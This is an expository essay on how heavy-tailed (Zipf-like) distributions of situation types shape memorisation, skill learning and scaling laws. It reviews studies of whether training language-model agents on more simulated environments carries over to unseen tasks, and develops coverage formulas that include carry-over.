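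Suppose a type appears once among $n$ training examples. Its probability may be about $1/n$, in which case it will come back and is worth learning, or the type may be so rare that learning it has almost no value. The learner can't tell which from a single example. Under a heavy tail, types with a probability near $1/n$ together make up a substantial share of cases, so a learner that ignores every type it has seen only once loses a lot of accuracy.

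Feldman considers a case with $s=1$, 50,000 types and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. Failing to fit one of these raises the learner's error rate by at least 0.47/50,000 on average, about five times the probability of the rarest type. Feldman estimates that ignoring all of them adds about 7 percentage points, though multiplying the rounded numbers gives 8. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next example belongs to an unseen type is also 17%, so even a learner that fits every example will keep meeting new types.

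Vitaly Feldman calls an example memorised if the system gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. In later experiments, he and Chiyuan Zhang found many such examples in standard image collections, some mislabelled and others correctly labelled but unusual. Removing the memorised examples lowered accuracy significantly. They also found pairs in which deleting one training image made the classifier fail on a similar-looking test image while leaving its other answers almost unchanged.

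Training methods that protect privacy give indirect evidence, because they limit how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, which vary more, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. Other work found that the examples private models get wrong are mostly unusual ones.

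So a developer of driving systems shouldn't discard the only recording of a strange event as an outlier. But the theorem assumes that the learner can't predict many of the singletons' labels from the other examples. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

### Skills learned one at a time

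Michaud and colleagues replace situation types with skills, which they call quanta. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often each skill is needed in text follows Zipf's law. After the network has learned $k$ skills, the loss it can still remove is proportional to $k^{-(s-1)}$, the same expression as for a builder who makes scenarios for the $k$ most common situation types.

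If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as network size to the power $-(s-1)$. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the loss falls as the number of examples to the power $-(s-1)/s$, as it does for Hutter's learner. Adding data therefore doesn't help a network that has no parameters left for new skills, and enlarging a network doesn't help if it has already learned every skill its data can teach.

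To test the model, the researchers trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with $s=1.4$. Each puzzle was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, in rough order of frequency, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly at about the predicted rates.

The evidence from real language is much less precise. In the Pythia family of language models, loss fell as model size to the power −0.083, which implies an $s$ of 1.083. The researchers then grouped 10,000 of one model's correct predictions by the weights involved, and the group sizes gave an $s$ of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible, but they imply very different data requirements. Cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes about 150,000 times as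 much data at $s=1.24$ and about $10^{13}$ times as much at $s=1.083$.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained more than 110 models with up to 6 billion parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. For a typical token, the loss stayed flat, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off. The times of these drops followed a power law, and summing the drops reproduced the smooth decline in total loss.

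This supports the claim that a smooth average can hide many small steps. It is weaker evidence about Zipf's law for skills, because a model may learn something late because it is difficult rather than rare. The researchers also fitted each token with a curve that had only one step, so the method could not count several smaller steps. Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens improve at several model sizes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) likewise derives a power-law distribution of subtasks but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

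Wang and colleagues also used their measurements to give more weight to the texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss then fell 11% faster. A developer could similarly introduce rare scenarios when a system is ready to learn from them, although an 11% gain is small compared with the multiples in the table above.

### What rare types have in common

Most of these theories assume that rare types have nothing useful in common. Hutter's learner has no information about a type until it appears, and Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent. Newer work often makes the same assumption. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) divides a task into independent sub-problems, and in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) nothing about one type "can be inferred from other templates". Feldman's result needs only a weaker assumption, that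 there are a significant number of types the learner can't predict in advance.

Michaud and colleagues say that skills may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticizes their model for leaving this out, and describes research that maps such dependencies, in which practice at one skill reduces the data needed for another.

In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) analyzed learning when types share parts. They generated data from an artificial grammar in which a label expands into two symbols and each of those expands into two more. With 25 symbols and 25 rules for each, there are 390,625 possible inputs. If all the rules are equally common, their theory predicts that learning every rule takes roughly 15,600 examples, or 4% of the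 number of possible inputs. A learner that had to see each input once would still fail on about 96% of new cases after that many examples.

They then made the frequencies of the rules at one level follow Zipf's law and trained image-recognition networks to predict the label. After a delay that depended on the grammar, the error fell as a power law with exponent $(s-1)/s$, the same rate as for a learner that memorises. Sharing parts greatly reduced the number of things to learn, but the rare parts still set the long-run rate. When the task was to predict the next symbol, the grammar set the rate, and Zipf's exponent affected only the details of the curve.

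For roads and offices, the exponent that matters may therefore be the one for individual parts, such as a hidden pedestrian, a missing approval or a wrong total, rather than for their combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a system that has memorised rare examples can sometimes handle new combinations of them.

Generalisation helps more when the tail is heavier. Suppose that a system correctly handles nine out of ten cases of types it has never seen. A pure memoriser would need 100 times as much data to fail as rarely when $s=2$, 1,000 times as much when $s=1.5$, and 100,000 times as much when $s=1.25$. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and no theory here predicts the real one for a driving system or an office assistant.

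## Does training on more environments help with situations never trained on?

The coverage formula treats each scenario as covering only its own type. Researchers can check that assumption by training a system on some scenarios and testing it on others, and the result depends heavily on how different the two sets are. The test scenarios may be new instances of a familiar type, such as another level of the same game, or new types from the same field, such as an unfamiliar shopping app after practice on other apps. They may also come from a different field, such as chemistry after practice on documents.

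Most of these studies use "environment" in the wider sense, for a simulated app, game or puzzle generator that can supply thousands of tasks.

### New instances of a familiar type

In the best-known early experiment, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) used Procgen, their set of video games whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same game. Agents trained on few levels did well on those but badly on new ones, and they generally needed hundreds of training levels before they could handle others. If each game counts as one type, one scenario per type would have been far too few.

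Language models start with much more knowledge. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments: a web shop, a quiz with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. After the larger model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%.

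### New fields

Xi and colleagues also tested each model in the four environments where it hadn't trained. Training raised scores by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but by only about 3 points on average in the others. The score fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment.

The effect depended on what the environments had in common. After the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the search-engine quiz, its shopping score rose from 29% to 47%, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on the grid world instead lowered the shopping score to 10%. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers think the model came to rely on that list.

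Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta ran a similar experiment in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B and four environments. They first gave the model examples from three of the environments so that it had some success in all four, then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in a single environment. The table shows each copy's average result over the other three environments. The last column is for training in which irrelevant text sometimes appeared in what the model read.

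| Training environment | Change there (points) | Average change elsewhere | The same, with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +60.6 | −6.7 | −5.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +28.7 | −4.7 | −0.3 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | +35.7 | −3.7 | −2.5 |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | +20.2 | −2.2 | not tested |

All twelve individual scores behind the third column fell, which contradicts the coverage formula's assumption that a new scenario can't reduce coverage. Training on Sokoban and SciWorld, where the model has to read long descriptions and plan many steps, did the least damage. Realism didn't help, since the household simulator did worse than an abstract puzzle. Because they had only four environments, Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The test with irrelevant text is stronger evidence because it changed only what the model read, not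 the tasks. The irrelevant text reduced the damage in all three environments where they tried it.

One study found that training in one environment slightly helps performance elsewhere, and the other found that it slightly hurts. The difference may be because Meta's model had already trained in three of the four environments and so had more skill to lose. In both studies, the effect elsewhere was small compared with the gain in the training environment.

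A general skill can carry over much further. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could run commands, edit files and execute code. The models trained on questions about documents such as encyclopedia entries, fiction and news, which the researchers stored as files in the sandbox. The tests covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents, instruction-following and software repair.

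| Test in the sandbox | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-Coder-30B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 41.5 → 42.7 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 56.7 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 23.9 → 36.1 |
| Instruction-following | 29.0 → 38.7 | 40.3 → 38.0 |
| Software repair | 11.2 → 12.8 | 45.0 → 48.0 |

Before training, the small model scored lower on mathematics with the computer than the 46.0 it scored without it. It used the computer inefficiently, taking about 24 turns per task, compared with seven after training. So training mostly taught it to use a computer, a skill that every test needed. The larger model could already use a computer, and its scores changed by three points or less, apart from a big gain on long documents. This kind of carry-over can happen only once, because a model that has learned the shared skill gains nothing from learning it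 again.

### More environments within one field

Some tests fall between those extremes, using new types of task from the same field. Surge AI, which sells training environments, reports that training a model in its simulated office tools raised the score by 17.3 points on held-out tasks of the same kind. The gains on three public tests of tool use were 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points. The company has an interest in good results, but it would have little reason to invent smaller gains on outside tests.

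Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*. Each is a program that generates an unlimited supply of one kind of problem, such as Sudoku, sorting or integration, and checks the answers. They set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and accuracy on the 50 unseen environments improved as the set grew. Since a single environment can generate endless problems, the improvement must have come from the variety of problems, not their number.

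Training on all 400 also helped outside the puzzles. A model that had stopped improving on its original training data gained 3.4 points on average across six tests of mathematics, coding and logic. Continuing its original training instead raised the average by 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing.

*Agent-World* (2026) compared training on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments in which a model uses software tools. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no such training to 38.5% with all the environments. Scores jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly. This curve looks roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in environments adds about the same amount to the score. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review, reports the same shape for the daVinci-Env collection of over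 45,000 environments, made from more than 10,000 software projects. Coverage under Zipf's law with $s=1$ also grows logarithmically, but so do many other quantities, so the shape alone doesn't show that situations follow Zipf's law.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10, so a smaller second gain would be expected even if each added environment helped equally. The paper's explanation, that later environments overlapped with earlier ones, is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

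Spreading a fixed amount of data across more domains also helps. *DIVE* (2026) kept the number of training examples at 12,000 and drew them from one to four domains. Performance on unfamiliar tools improved steadily as the number of domains grew, whereas adding examples without more variety mainly improved performance on familiar tools.

### A formula for variety

The most detailed study is *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026). They had an AI model write 64 simulated apps, with 10,472 functions that an agent can call, and 458,752 tasks. They trained 849 models on different selections of these, using four sizes of Qwen3.5 (2 to 27 billion parameters). They tested the models on four more apps from the same generator and on AppWorld, an independent set of everyday tasks in nine apps.

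Concentrating the tasks in eight apps worked best when there were 64 to 512 tasks in total, while spreading them over all 64 apps worked best from 4,096 tasks upwards. So the models benefited from some repetition within an app before more apps became worthwhile. Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's functions, so the models hadn't exhausted the apps.

Szot and colleagues summarise all the runs in one formula for each size of model:

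$$\text{score}=\sigma\bigl(c_0+c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\bigr)\;\sigma\bigl(b_0+b_T\log_2 T\bigr)^{\nu},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of tasks per app, $S$ the number of different databases for each task, and $D$ the amount of irrelevant data in each database. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the untrained model's performance and 1 is the best any trained model reached. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The part with $A$, $S$ and $D$ sets a ceiling on the score, and the part with $T$ determines how close the model gets to it.

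With the published constants for the 9-billion-parameter model, the predicted score is 0.66 for training on eight apps with 1,024 tasks each and 0.75 for 64 apps with 128 tasks each. Both sets contain 8,192 tasks, with $S=1$ and $D=2$. Increasing the tasks per app from 128 to 1,024 would bring the model trained on 64 apps only 5% closer to its ceiling of 0.80.

The ceiling itself rises slowly. When variety $ASD$ is large, the distance between the ceiling and 1 shrinks roughly as

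$$(A\,S\,D)^{-0.34}$$

for this model, where 0.34 is $c_A$ divided by $\ln 2$. Each doubling of variety therefore removes at most about a fifth of the remaining distance. Cutting the distance from 0.20 to 0.02 would take about 1,500 times as much variety. The uncovered share under Zipf's law with $s=1.34$ shrinks at the same rate, but the resemblance may mean little, because the researchers chose the curve's form and the number of apps went only from 8 to 64. The formula did predict the most expensive 25% of the runs well after fitting to the rest, with an average error of 0.03. A formula that used only the total number of tasks was wrong by 0.17.

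More varied training tasks improved ordinary scores modestly. After training on 32,768 tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 56% on AppWorld's harder tasks with a varied selection and 53% with a less varied one, up from 26% before training. The largest model gained almost nothing from the varied selection. Training the middle-sized model on the entire collection, for four passes instead of one, raised its score to 77%, but its score on the four held-out apps rose only from 63% to 64%.

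All of these runs used supervised training, in which the model imitates another AI system's successful attempts. The curve might differ for reinforcement learning, and Szot and colleagues caution that their formula may not hold for data generated in other ways.

### Environments that programs and models generate

Generated environments are cheap enough to produce in these large numbers. But a program or model can produce only what someone asked for or what the model learned in training, which may not include the missing rare types.

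The Apple collection shows how types of task get left out of training. The researchers chose eight categories of app in advance, including shopping, music, finance and messaging. They asked for short, unambiguous tasks that change something in a single app. The pipeline rejected any task its own solver couldn't complete, and the training set kept only tasks that the AI system being imitated solved within four attempts. Each rule is reasonable, but together they exclude vague requests, jobs that require asking the customer a question, and tasks too hard for that system. Such cases probably make up much of the heavy tail of office work.

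Some situation types missing from training did not need their own scenarios. AppWorld includes tasks that combine information from several apps, and the models improved greatly on its harder tasks after training on one app at a time. This fits the learning theory for situations that share parts.

Training on other generated data has lowered performance. Szot and colleagues trained models on Nvidia's Nemotron-Agentic, a collection of about 335,000 conversations in which a language model simulates the tools' replies. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld's harder tasks fell from 26% to 21%. The researchers attribute the drop to the data's simplicity and short tasks.

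Test results can also overstate generalization when the training and test environments come from the same generator. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), performance improved steadily as the training set grew from 240 to 969 generated apps, and the paper calls the trend linear and proposes to extrapolate it. But the same generator built the 149 test apps, using the instructions in the evaluation set. The result is good evidence that training carries over to new apps within the generator's range, but only weak evidence about anything outside it.

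Suppose $s=1$ and a generator can produce only the 10,000 most common of a million types. If training on one type doesn't help with others, coverage can't exceed 68%, whether the generator makes 100,000 scenarios or 100 million. If the generator can instead produce all million types, each as often as it occurs in real life, a million scenarios would contain only about 217,000 different types, the same as a million random records. Nearly four in five scenarios would repeat a type already in the set.

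Developers can filter out near-copies, as some methods in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) do. This saves computing but doesn't supply the missing types. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading AI models build their environments but found it hard to keep the quality high without human help, so they wrote all 400 themselves.

Training on generated problems can still work better than training on real ones when the real ones are all alike. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that Llama3.1-8B did better on mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic coding problems than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The synthetic problems covered four kinds of exercise, such as predicting a program's output. The comparison changed both the source of the problems and the number of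 kinds, so it can't show which mattered.

### Adding carry-over to the coverage formula

Suppose that each scenario teaches $g$ types of similar frequency, counting its own, and that no two scenarios teach the same type. Then $K$ scenarios cover as much as $gK$ scenarios without carry-over:

$$C(K)=\frac{H(gK,s)}{H(N,s)}$$

With $s=1$ the sum $H$ grows logarithmically, so with a million types carry-over adds about $\ln g/14.39$ to coverage, or 16 percentage points for $g=10$. This gain is fixed regardless of the number of scenarios, and each further tenfold increase in scenarios still adds only 16 points.

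To change the rate, $g$ has to grow as the system learns more. In the last row of this table, each scenario reaches $\sqrt K$ types on average:

| Types per scenario | 100 scenarios | 1,000 | 10,000 | Scenarios needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g=1$ | 36% | 52% | 68% | about 237,000 |
| $g=10$ | 52% | 68% | 84% | about 23,700 |
| $g=\sqrt K$ | 52% | 76% | 100% | about 3,800 |

If carry-over grows with the number of trained types $K$, a tenfold increase in $K$ adds 24 points of coverage instead of 16. For $s=1.5$ and unlimited types, the uncovered share falls as $K^{-0.5}$ without carry-over. A fixed carry-over of $g=10$ cuts that share to about a third at every $K$, so it still falls as $K^{-0.5}$. If $g=\sqrt K$, the share falls faster, as $K^{-0.75}$.

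The assumption that the extra types are new is optimistic. A scenario about an invoice with an unusual fault may mostly improve the system's handling of ordinary invoices, which it could already process. If nine of the ten types a scenario reaches are already covered, $g$ is effectively 1. The experiments on new fields also include cases where a scenario reduced coverage, which the formula does not account for.

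It is hard to tell from the published curves whether $g$ grows. The tests stayed the same while the training sets got bigger, and even with a fixed $g$, more training scenarios bring more of the test's types within reach of at least one scenario, so the score rises. When $s=1$, both fixed and growing carry-over can produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Growing carry-over makes the line steeper, but so would a lighter tail at first, and nobody has measured $s$ separately for these tests. The score could also level off while $g$ grows, because some test tasks may be too hard for a small model whatever it has trained on.

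A more direct experiment would count how many types of situation it was never trained on a system newly handles after its hundredth training scenario, and again after its ten-thousandth. The count would have to weight each type by how often it occurs in use.
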